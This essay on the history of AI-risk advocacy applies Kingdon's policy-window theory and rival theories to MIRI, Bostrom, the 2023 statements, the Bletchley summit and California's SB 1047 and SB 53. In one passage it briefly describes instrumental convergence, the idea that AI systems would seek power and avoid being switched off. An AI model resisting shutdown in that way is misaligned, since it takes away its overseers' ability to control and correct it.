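Kingdon thought advocates needed to get people used to an idea, which he called softening up, because a proposal that few had heard of would usually fail, even at a favourable moment. In the extracts reprinted in *Garbage Can*, he describes people drafting proposals, amending them after criticism and floating them again, in a process that "may be endless". People often form new ideas by recombining old ones, so an advocate can contribute without inventing anything.

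Specialists need time to find the faults in a proposal and get over their dislike of it, and politicians need some assurance that voters won't find it alarming. A member of Congress may introduce a bill with no chance of passing just to learn who objects. BloombergQuint's *Americans embrace change but only when it comes gradually* summarizes Kingdon's conclusion that this preparation can take decades of speeches, hearings, studies and conferences. The article quotes Barack Obama wondering whether he had come "10 or 20 years too early".

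Softening up requires much less of people than coupling does. They can help without having access to officials, a finished proposal, or even knowing one another. The Singularity Institute's founders had no allies in Congress, but they could still have helped with softening up.

### The advice of January 2000

Yudkowsky had thought about how to introduce people to a strange idea before the institute existed. *Memetics* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message sent to a transhumanist mailing list on 2 January, gives ten "suggestions" in the style of the Ten Commandments. Its title refers to the study of ideas as things that spread and compete as they pass from mind to mind. Yudkowsky advises writers to convey enough "future shock" for the audience to feel it, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". They should first offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor, because many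 people have learned to disapprove of wanting immortality and wealth. Since a short article has no room for every caveat, writers should put the caveats on web pages that the article mentions.

Yudkowsky also insisted on honesty. "The Plan to Singularity", the source of his advice, called this rule "invariance under the whole story". A magazine article could be vague about how a superhuman intelligence would help people, but readers who followed the links and learned that he expected it to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule should not feel that the article had deceived them. Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, approved of the list of advice and told Yudkowsky that far too many transhumanists missed the point about not frightening people.

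The plan also set the order in which advocates would approach audiences, beginning with possible founders, donors, writers and very good programmers. Yudkowsky guessed that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful recruit. Advocates would then try to win over Silicon Valley through magazines such as *Wired*. They would prepare the general public only if they had to, and Yudkowsky thought it might be best if the Singularity never became a "public policy" issue.

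Yudkowsky's method resembles what Kingdon saw in Washington, where people also tried out ideas on friendly specialists before taking them to a wider audience. But Yudkowsky wanted people to get used to an idea so that government would leave it alone. He advised readers to oppose any regulation of AI and to be ready to evade it if it passed. He had not yet begun to warn about AI, so he first meant to use softening up to make people welcome the technology governments were worrying about in 2023.

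### What officials had heard before ChatGPT

If two decades of talk softened up governments, some officials should already have been familiar with the argument about AI risk when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and made AI a subject of daily news.

Some evidence suggests that the early work prepared the ground for later government action. By 2011 the Singularity Institute listed *TIME*, NPR and *The New York Times* among the outlets that had covered its annual Summit. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much larger audience in 2014. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where they agreed on 23 principles, one of which called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks. In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution supporting the principles. The resolution imposed no duties, but it brought the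 subject before legislators who could later pass a law.

The British government went a little further in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, where it promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned" means having goals that conflict with human ones, so the government was expressing the same worry as Yudkowsky and Bostrom 14 months before ChatGPT was released.

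The US executive branch looks much less prepared. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's framework to analyse 63 AI documents that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and selected for its AI website. He read about 2,300 pages and marked each paragraph for the problems, solutions and events it mentioned. He also recorded where the documents framed AI as a source of innovation, a contest with other countries, or an ethical matter.

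Innovation was the dominant frame in 40 of the 63 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. Ethics appeared somewhere in 57, often in an introduction or mission statement, with little about it in the recommendations. The most common "problem" was how to realize AI's benefits. Value alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals, was among the least discussed. Schiff grouped it with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable people, and the five together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned. He found that the well-publicized warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were "hardly present".

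Schiff did all the coding himself, and he left out congressional hearings, lobbying and private meetings, where softening up often happens. So some officials may have known the argument well but had no reason to put it in a strategy paper. At least one committee of officials had considered it, and concluded in the October 2016 White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little influence on current policy.

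Schiff suggests that officials passed over some ethical problems because nobody had offered a technically feasible solution, or because the solutions went against American attitudes to technology. Technical feasibility and fit with prevailing values are both among Kingdon's conditions for the survival of an idea. They apply easily to superintelligence, since in 2020 nobody could have given an agency a reliable test for whether an AI had the right goals.

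### The statements of 2023 and the British summit

In March 2023, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

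Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In the *Time* article that marked his break with the institute's old position, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments. He wanted countries to track sales of AI chips and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When a reporter asked about the article at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed.

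Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded the year before, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, fellow neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021.

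British policy changed within the same few months. The government proposed in a March 2023 white paper to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law for the time being. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of the same three companies, and in June he announced an international summit on AI safety. It took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible catastrophic harm. Britain also created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

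Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, concluded that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity. The crisis began with the release of new models in late 2022 and early 2023, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been developing the framing for two decades. This roughly fits Kingdon's theory, in which advocates develop ideas before a crisis draws attention to them. Politics was also favourable. According to Brookings, a change in the politics stream can be as small as the appointment of a single judge, and Britain had a new prime minister who was interested in technology and wanted an international role for the country after Brexit.

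The United States also acted. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report safety tests on any model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain, and that it had given him more to worry about. Biden had many other sources of advice, but the story is a reason not to assume that a politician who worries about AI got the worry from the people who had been raising it longest. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, the kind of reversal Kingdon would expect when an administration changes.

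### A senator with a bill

Kingdon wrote that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Of the people in this history, Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, best fits that description.

Wiener published an outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 to get reactions, and introduced the full version, SB 1047, in February 2024. It applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers would have to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could sue a company whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. An early version would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, but Wiener dropped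 that provision after industry objected.

Three outside groups were official sponsors of the bill, meaning they helped develop and promote it. One was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group behind the one-sentence statement. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Both houses passed it in August 2024, just before the session ended. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything dangerous.

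Wiener's case has all the elements of Kingdon's model that are hard to find in the history of the Singularity Institute. He had a vote, a committee system to work through, a written proposal, and a deadline, and ChatGPT had made the problem familiar.

The events after the veto are an even better example of softening up. Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, Wiener wrote a narrower bill that drew on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An advocate had floated a proposal, learned who objected, amended it and floated it again, as Kingdon described. But a state senator and organizations that had not existed in 2000 did this, and it took them about two years.

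None of Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's early proposals is in either bill. The size threshold looks more like the limit on computing power that Hibbard drafted in 2003, although his limit was on a machine's speed. The drafters of the 2020s probably arrived at theirs independently. If the early advocates softened people up, it was mostly to the problem rather than to the proposals, which other people developed later.

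### The institute turns to governments

The Singularity Institute, by then called MIRI, changed its strategy at about the same time. In the plan of 2000, Yudkowsky had mentioned "the first time we want to talk to a Congressperson" as something that might happen a few years later and require a separate committee. In December 2023 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, joined a private Senate forum on the gravest risks of AI. A month later he announced that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because he and his colleagues no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

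*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) uses MIRI's text "The Problem" to represent the people who fear extinction, and compares it with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement from critics of AI's present harms. The paper finds that the MIRI text explicitly calls for countries to halt AI development together or regulate it strictly, and repeatedly demands an "off switch". In November 2025, MIRI's researchers also published a draft treaty that would limit the scale of AI training and have inspectors track the chips. Hibbard had suggested much the same enforcement to Yudkowsky in 2003.

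By Kingdon's standards, MIRI had now become a typical policy entrepreneur, with a proposal, an audience of officials and patience. By the end of 2026, no policy window had opened for its proposal. The US government was acting by then, but mostly through voluntary arrangements. Lawfare reported in October that a June 2026 executive order had called for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models. In June, however, the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

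International action was weaker, and nobody had agreed to anything like a halt. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies signed a call for AI safety in Paris in November 2026, but it set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States and China did not join. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI that month, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

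### Hindsight

Because we know what came next, it is too easy to call the years from 2000 to 2022 "softening up." People talk about almost any policy long before it is adopted, so a historian who works backward from the policy will almost always find earlier talk. Cairney warns that Kingdon's concepts are flexible enough for scholars to use nearly everywhere, and that this flexibility is also a weakness.

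The Foresight Institute, which gave Bostrom and Yudkowsky some of their first audiences, is a good comparison. Its founders began warning about self-copying nanomachines in 1986. They held conferences and wrote guidelines, and their president appeared before a congressional committee, so their softening up was at least as thorough as the Singularity Institute's. No government has adopted controls on self-copying nanomachines, because nobody has built any. If someone had built them in 2022, historians would probably now describe Foresight's work as preparation for a policy.

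This comparison suggests that the technology's arrival mattered more than the preparation. Hinton said in 2023 that he had changed his mind about how soon machines might surpass people, citing the performance of recent models as a main reason, although he could presumably have read Bostrom at any time in the previous two decades. The heads of the AI companies also had a standing with Sunak that no nonprofit could match. A sceptic can therefore argue that ChatGPT and a few famous people would have produced much the same statements and the same summit without the early advocates.

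The advocates also influenced the industry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of general AI. He may have been teasing, since Yudkowsky would hate to have that effect. If he was even partly right, the advocates helped to create the company whose product opened the policy window. Their influence on government would then be larger, but the case would fit Kingdon's theory less well, because he expected windows to open for reasons that had little to do with the people waiting for them.

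### How little the public had softened

Softening up should also leave some trace in public opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

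Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four random messages, and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Respondents saw each message three or four times on average, alongside different messages each time. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they may call everything important.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues report that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter, the one-sentence statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, after news stories about a teenager's suicide following conversations with a chatbot.

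The result is more convincing because the researchers say that warnings of extinction had moved them to act. It shows only that other messages worked better, and people can believe a message without being persuaded to act on it. In several polls the researchers cite, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. Still, after two decades of advocacy and three years of heavy news coverage, the advocates' central claim was the least effective way to get the public to act.

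That doesn't refute Kingdon's theory, since he thought specialists the public never sees do most of the work on proposals. Trippenbach and colleagues note that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues that most voters consider a low priority. If the early advocates did prepare the ground, they did so among researchers, donors and officials. In 2000, Yudkowsky put the general public last in his order of audiences, which would have had that effect.

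### Tracing a cause

Evidence that the early work affected later policy would have to connect particular people, and several such links exist. A link could be a drafter's account of where an idea came from, a funder's record of who paid for a proposal, or an official who learned the argument from the advocates.

| Person or funder | Link to the early advocates | Later part in policy |
|---|---|---|
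| Jaan Tallinn | Donor to the Singularity Institute | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter |
| Paul Christiano | Took part in the institute's workshop of November 2012 | Became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
| Jade Leung | Helped to lead AI governance research at Bostrom's institute | Became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute |
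| Open Philanthropy | Grew out of GiveWell, which had examined the Singularity Institute | Funded the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047 |

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) offers some support for the view that the early work prepared the ground. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks the main arguments that AI will seek catastrophic amounts of power don't succeed. But in discussing what this means for governance, he points to Sunak's summit, SB 1047 and more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute. A critic of an argument has no reason to exaggerate its influence, unless he wants to show that the matter is urgent.

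These links make it hard to believe that the early network had no effect, but they don't show how large the effect was. Christiano and Leung were able people who had both worked for other employers in between, including OpenAI, and the two governments might have hired similar experts from somewhere else. Comparing Britain with France and Germany is suggestive at best. ChatGPT reached all three countries at about the same time, and Britain called the summit. Britain had Bostrom's institute at Oxford and a similar centre at Cambridge that Tallinn had helped to found, but it also had DeepMind's headquarters and a prime minister looking for a cause, which might also explain the summit.

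The advocates' early work could have prepared the ground for government action despite their hostility to legislation. Kingdon compared the development of ideas to natural selection, which involves no intention. Anyone can use a published argument, including legislators the author did not want to involve. Yudkowsky could have softened up governments even while hoping they would never take an interest. Bostrom, by contrast, called for public debate and international cooperation in his 2002 paper.

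This reply preserves the claim that softening up occurred, but somewhat weakens the claim that the advocates were policy entrepreneurs. Kingdon's entrepreneur prepares people for a proposal in order to get it adopted later. If the preparation was accidental, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses are closer to I. J. Good, who supplied an idea that others used, and the policy entrepreneurs are Wiener and the Center for AI Safety. Bostrom has a better claim to the title, since he wanted from the start for governments to act and built an institute whose researchers later advised them.

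Yearly interviews like Kingdon's could have settled much of this. A researcher who had asked the same British and American officials each year from 2015 to 2023 what worried them about AI would know whether they mentioned superintelligence more and more often before ChatGPT or suddenly started to afterwards. Anyone who asks them now has to rely on their memories of the time before the subject became respectable.

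## Other theories of how advocates change a field

Kingdon's theory fits Wiener, who had a bill and a vote, much better than it fits the Singularity Institute, which mainly wanted to persuade researchers. Other scholars have theories about advocates who have to win over a profession, a group of organizations or many governments at once.

Two of these theories come from sociology. Paul DiMaggio wrote about "institutional entrepreneurs" in 1988. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain how new ways of thinking gain a place in a field. The other three, from international relations, are Peter Haas's work on "epistemic communities" (1992), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's on "norm entrepreneurs" (1998), and Charli Carpenter's more recent work on "gatekeepers".

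| Theory | Who acts | Whom they have to persuade | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entrepreneurs (Kingdon) | A person with a proposal | Officials and legislators | The government takes up the proposal |
| Scientific/intellectual movements (Frickel and Gross) | People with a shared research programme | Others in their field | Followers, prestige and a lasting place in the field |
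| Institutional entrepreneurs (DiMaggio) | Organized people with resources | Organizations of the same kind | A new practice that everyone treats as normal |
| Norm entrepreneurs (Finnemore and Sikkink) | Campaigners with a moral cause | First a few governments, then most | A standard that governments follow as a matter of course |
| Gatekeepers (Carpenter) | Campaigners with a new issue | The leading organizations in an advocacy network | Those organizations adopt the issue |
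| Epistemic communities (Haas) | Recognized experts who agree about a problem | Governments that are unsure about it | Governments act on the experts' view |

### Movements inside a field

Frickel and Gross's theory most closely matches what the AI risk advocates were doing around 2000. They define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from others in the field. If nobody resists, the work is ordinary research. A movement is also political, because its members want a larger share of the field's attention, jobs and money.

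Frickel explained the theory's underlying idea in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014). He thought an idea wins when its champions build networks and alliances to support it. He considered it largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed him, was then running MIRI, so at least one of the advocates was studying the theory himself.

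The theory has four main propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people have complaints about the main tendencies in their field.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to resources such as jobs, funding and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed if its members can spend time with potential recruits, for example in laboratories and at conferences.
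4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that appeal to the concerns of people already in the field.

These are tendencies, so one exception doesn't refute them. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a blog post on the philosophy of social science, objects that "general theory" is too grand a name for them, because they are generalizations about what helps a movement and don't explain in detail how particular institutions and networks changed what people thought. Frickel had explained this for one field in an earlier book.

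### How geneticists built a field around chemical hazards

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, who were studying mustard gas in Edinburgh, discovered that chemicals can cause mutations. Geneticists used such chemicals as laboratory tools for the next two decades. A few of them worried that pesticides, drugs and food additives might be damaging human genes, but Frickel (2004) explains in *Chemical Consequences* that colleagues, administrators, foundations and industry mostly ignored or resisted them. Even Auerbach did not want to test one chemical after another, because she saw no fun in it.

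In 1968 James Crow, a geneticist at the University of Wisconsin, warned of a "genetic emergency" in which huge numbers of people would be exposed to a supposedly harmless chemical before anyone discovered that it caused many mutations. Much of the harm would fall on later generations, so nobody could point to victims, and proof would come too late to prevent the damage. This danger resembled the one that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later described.

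Alexander Hollaender founded the Environmental Mutagen Society with a small group of colleagues early in 1969, soon after stepping down as director of the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. (A mutagen is anything that causes mutations.) The society had 87 members that June and 452 a year later. There were fewer than two conferences, workshops or similar events a year on the subject between 1964 and 1968, and about 13 a year from 1969 to 1976. The journal *Mutation Research*, founded in 1964, added a section on environmental mutagens in 1973.

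The society's leaders could do things that the founders of the Singularity Institute couldn't. Of the 24 officers and council members in August 1970, 13 worked for government institutions, and nearly all the members outside the universities had both administrative and research posts. Many could therefore put their own staff and equipment to work on the problem. Every academic among them had tenure, so none risked a career by taking up an unfashionable subject. Joshua Lederberg, who later wrote with Zuckerman about neglected problems, publicized the danger in a newspaper column.

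Status also gave the society access to government. Several members belonged to the National Academy of Sciences, and two committees of its research council helped organize meetings and training on mutagens. Three members of the society testified at a Senate hearing on chemicals in 1971. Senator Abraham Ribicoff, who chaired the hearing, then asked the society to evaluate what three federal agencies had told him about food safety. Nobody in Congress asked the Singularity Institute to check an agency's work in 2003, although Sherman was interested in the institute's subject.

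Government laboratories had their own reasons to cooperate. Federal support for basic research fell by 10% in real terms between 1968 and 1971, and biologists at Oak Ridge needed work with an obvious public benefit. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 then allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to require tests of whether new chemicals caused mutations. Frickel argues that this created a formal market for the field's knowledge. The geneticists no longer had to convince every chemical company that the danger was real, because a company might need the tests whether or not it agreed.

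Frickel makes a good case that organizing mattered, since most of the theory and techniques had existed for years before the field did. It's harder to tell from the numbers what caused what. Entries for chemical mutagens in the index of *Mutation Research* rose about sevenfold per volume between 1968 and 1972, while entries for radiation rose by about a quarter. But research on chemical mutagens had already begun to grow quickly in 1968, before the society existed. Frickel also published the book a year before the general theory, so the case's fit with the theory isn't independent evidence that the theory is right.

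Success also changed the field's focus. In 1973 the biochemist Bruce Ames argued that cancer-causing chemicals also cause mutations, and his quick bacterial test became a standard way to screen for cancer risks. Researchers gradually paid less attention to mutations people pass on to their children, which had been the founders' main worry. The geneticist Hermann Muller had anticipated this in 1950, when he complained to Lederberg that mutation research should not be "a tail to the cancer kite".

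The geneticists had higher status than the AI risk advocates, and they had something to test. A laboratory in 1969 could expose bacteria or mice to a chemical and count the mutations, but nobody in 2000 could experiment on a self-improving AI. Because the geneticists had both advantages, comparing the two cases can't show which mattered more. Weld and Etzioni also had both in 1994, but they didn't build an organization around their work on harmless software agents. Their work drew little response, which suggests that status and feasible research aren't enough alone, although AI was also much less capable then.

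### The four propositions and the AI risk advocates

The first proposition looks false for 2000, since the institute's founders and Bostrom were all outsiders to AI research. Minsky, a high-status insider, had a similar worry but didn't organize anything. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff note a common criticism that only a minority of people at the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute in Oxford had a background in technical AI research.

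It came closer to being true in 2014, when Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, began to warn publicly about machines more intelligent than people. Russell had the sort of complaint that Frickel and Gross describe. He thought AI researchers were wrong to judge a machine by how well it achieved the goal they had given it, because people can't state everything they care about. In 2016 he founded a centre at Berkeley to develop machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Bengio and Hinton added their much greater prestige in 2023.

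A defender of the theory could say that the movement within AI research began with Russell, and that the earlier advocates were an outside group who supplied some of its ideas. This is reasonable, since a movement within a field needs members in that field. But if nothing counts as a movement until prominent insiders join, the first proposition becomes true by definition. It is safer to say that outsiders started this movement and insiders helped it grow. The proposition also doesn't explain why insiders such as Hinton changed their minds when they did.

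**Resources.** The second proposition fits the timing well. While the institute was poor, the subject had almost no following among AI researchers. Campos and Schiff call 2015 a turning point, because Musk's gift and the founding of OpenAI brought in far more money than the cause had ever had. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given $330 million in this area, which paid for fellowships, conferences, academic research and new organizations. (Their dates for the early period are less reliable. They say that the institute turned to the risks of AI in 2005, but it had published its guidelines on Friendly AI in 2001.)

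Money may have helped the field grow, and growth may have attracted more money, since donors like to support a cause that is becoming respectable. Neural networks also improved rapidly in the same years, so the timing alone can't show that money was the main cause of the growth.

Frickel and Gross expected a successful movement to need secure university posts, but the AI risk advocates did not have many. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk instead built their own intellectual ecosystem, which avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. AI companies also hired safety researchers, which gave the movement access to the most advanced systems. The geneticists had included industry scientists in their society from the start, but their base was in government laboratories.

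**Recruitment.** Around 2000 the advocates met mainly on mailing lists and at futurist gatherings, so most of their recruits were futurists and programmers. A doctoral student in machine learning was unlikely to meet any of the advocates. The third proposition predicts this, but the institute's lack of money doesn't explain it, because even a rich institute would have struggled to recruit AI researchers from a transhumanist mailing list.

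The advocates later gained access to universities. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which supports student research and holds an annual conference. Open Philanthropy had also helped support dozens of student AI safety clubs in the previous year. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain* adds that many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement with chapters around the world that aims to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

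The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the result as a pipeline of talent into AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of this may have come from funders deliberately following the theory. In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Frickel who might put such research to practical use, and Frickel replied that the theory was something like a recipe for changing a field, though still under development. Muehlhauser joined Open Philanthropy the next year. If funders did follow the recipe, that would partly explain why the theory fits later events, but not why it fits the years before 2014.

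**Framing.** The geneticists adapted their message to each audience. They spoke to the public about children with genetic diseases and to biologists about slow damage over many generations. They told researchers in neighbouring fields that work on mutations could help solve those fields' problems. Yudkowsky had thought carefully about how to present his ideas to newcomers, but he told AI researchers that most of their field was on the wrong track.

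Frickel and Gross emphasize intellectual identity, meaning the kind of thinker people take themselves to be. This helps explain the success of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016. A machine learning researcher could run the experiments it suggested and still feel like a machine learning researcher. To work on Friendly AI in 2001, the same person would have had to become something closer to a futurist.

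*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) gives some idea of how far the advocates' message has spread. It draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023, and on millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identifies three main debates about AI: how people create it, whether it resembles a mind, and how people should use it. The third includes whether to slow down or speed up its development. The advocates' question had become one of the main things people argue about, although that doesn't mean they had won the argument.

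In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their beliefs and how well they knew the arguments. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The concern has therefore spread much further than the theory behind it. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or people who aren't worried might not bother to read them.

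### Changing what organizations do

DiMaggio's institutional entrepreneurs are organized people with enough resources to create a new institution that serves interests they care about. They succeed when other organizations come to treat the new practice as normal. Scholars who developed this idea noticed that people at the centre of a field have the power to change it but have learned to take its habits for granted, while people at the edge can imagine alternatives but lack the power to introduce them.

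This describes the situation in 2000 well. Yudkowsky could imagine a field in which every project planned for the safety of a superhuman AI, partly because nobody had trained him to think otherwise, but he had no way to make projects do this. The people who later established such a practice ran AI companies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies, and 16 companies committed to doing the same at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

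In DiMaggio's theory, the institutional entrepreneurs were Anthropic and its rivals, and the early advocates at most influenced them. The theory explains why the institute's guidelines had so little effect in 2001. It is less helpful about where resources come from, which we would need to know to explain Thiel's gift.

Norm entrepreneurs promote a moral standard. Henri Dunant, who helped found the Red Cross, persuaded governments that armies should treat wounded soldiers and medical staff as neutral. Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of such a norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade a few governments. In the second, which begins once roughly a third of countries have accepted the norm, many others follow quickly because they want to look respectable. In the third, people follow the norm without thinking. Finnemore and Sikkink use the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines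 as an example of rapid spread. About 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December.

The advocates of 2000 weren't trying to persuade governments of a norm, so the theory can't explain much of their first decade. It might apply to MIRI's present campaign to halt the development of superhuman AI, which is still in the first stage. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 agreed that the danger deserved attention, but they didn't agree to forbid anything. MIRI also has no victims of superintelligence to introduce to officials, while landmine campaigners could introduce people who had lost their legs.

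### Gatekeepers

Carpenter studied why human rights and humanitarian campaigners take up some issues and neglect others that seem equally serious. She attributes much of this to a few central organizations, such as Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross. When one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups, donors and journalists treat it as legitimate, but if all the central organizations decline it, the issue usually makes no progress. These organizations consider an issue's merits, whether it suits their mission and their partners, and who is asking.

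One of her cases was autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". In 2009, a few academics founded a committee to oppose them but got little support from the main disarmament groups. Human Rights Watch published a report on the subject in November 2012, and a coalition of organizations launched an international campaign the following April, though the weapons had not changed much in those months.

Karnofsky is the best example of a gatekeeper in the history of AI risk. In 2016, four years after declining to recommend the Singularity Institute, he wrote that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he led, made the subject a priority. It gave MIRI $500,000 that year and $3.75 million in 2017. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's money also let it spread its own views about strategy, which were less pessimistic than MIRI's. The people who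 made the cause successful also changed what it was about, as happened in genetic toxicology.

Carpenter's approach has an advantage over the idea of a long policy window, because researchers can identify a gatekeeper in advance and record when it approves. The approach also explains why support grew much faster after one foundation changed its position. But it doesn't explain why Karnofsky changed his mind, and Thiel had supported the institute ten years earlier without waiting for any gatekeeper's approval.

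### Experts and governments

Haas uses the term "epistemic community" to mean a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share beliefs about what causes a problem, what counts as good evidence and what policy should achieve. Governments turn to these professionals when they face a technical problem they don't understand. Haas studied marine scientists who helped persuade Mediterranean countries to control pollution, even though some of their governments were hostile to one another. Mukherjee and Howlett add that the effects of such a community are hard to reverse, because its definition of a problem shapes later decisions.

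The AI risk advocates of around 2000 shared beliefs but lacked recognized expertise. The recognized experts on AI, or at least the 25 on Horvitz's panel, were sceptical as late as 2009. Haas would not have expected any government to act on the danger then. By 2023, ChatGPT had made officials unsure what was coming, and Hinton and Bengio were among the people warning them. Haas's theory therefore explains the timing of government interest better than the other four rival theories do.

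The weak point of Haas's theory here is that the experts disagreed. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, publicly dismissed the danger of extinction. A government could find expert advice on either side, and the theory doesn't explain why Sunak found one side more persuasive. His meeting with the heads of three AI companies is at least as good an explanation.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* also calls the people in this field an "epistemic community". It argues that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk merged into one. It examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and found that building the community and producing knowledge reinforced each other. For example, a newcomer might read a forum, get career advice there, win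 an essay prize and then write research that the next newcomer reads.

This is good evidence that AI safety is an organized community with its own habits of thought. It fits Frickel and Gross's account of a movement at least as well as Haas's theory, because the experts Haas describes already have authority that governments recognize. Treating the two meanings of "epistemic community" as the same would be conceptual stretching.

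### The theories side by side

The early history leaves three things to explain: AI researchers were slow to take up the subject, some donors supported it early, and governments recognized it late.

| Theory | Slow uptake among researchers | Early success with donors | Late recognition by governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entrepreneurs | Partly, because Friendly AI seemed unworkable | Only for offers with a deadline | Yes, once ChatGPT had appeared |
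| Scientific/intellectual movements | Yes | No, because it treats money as a cause | Mostly outside the theory |
| Institutional entrepreneurs | Yes, for lack of resources | No | Mostly outside the theory |
| Norm entrepreneurs | No | No | Weakly |
| Gatekeepers | Partly, if leading researchers are the gatekeepers | No for Thiel, yes for Open Philanthropy later | Partly |
| Epistemic communities | No, because it starts with experts who agree | No | Yes, though experts were divided |

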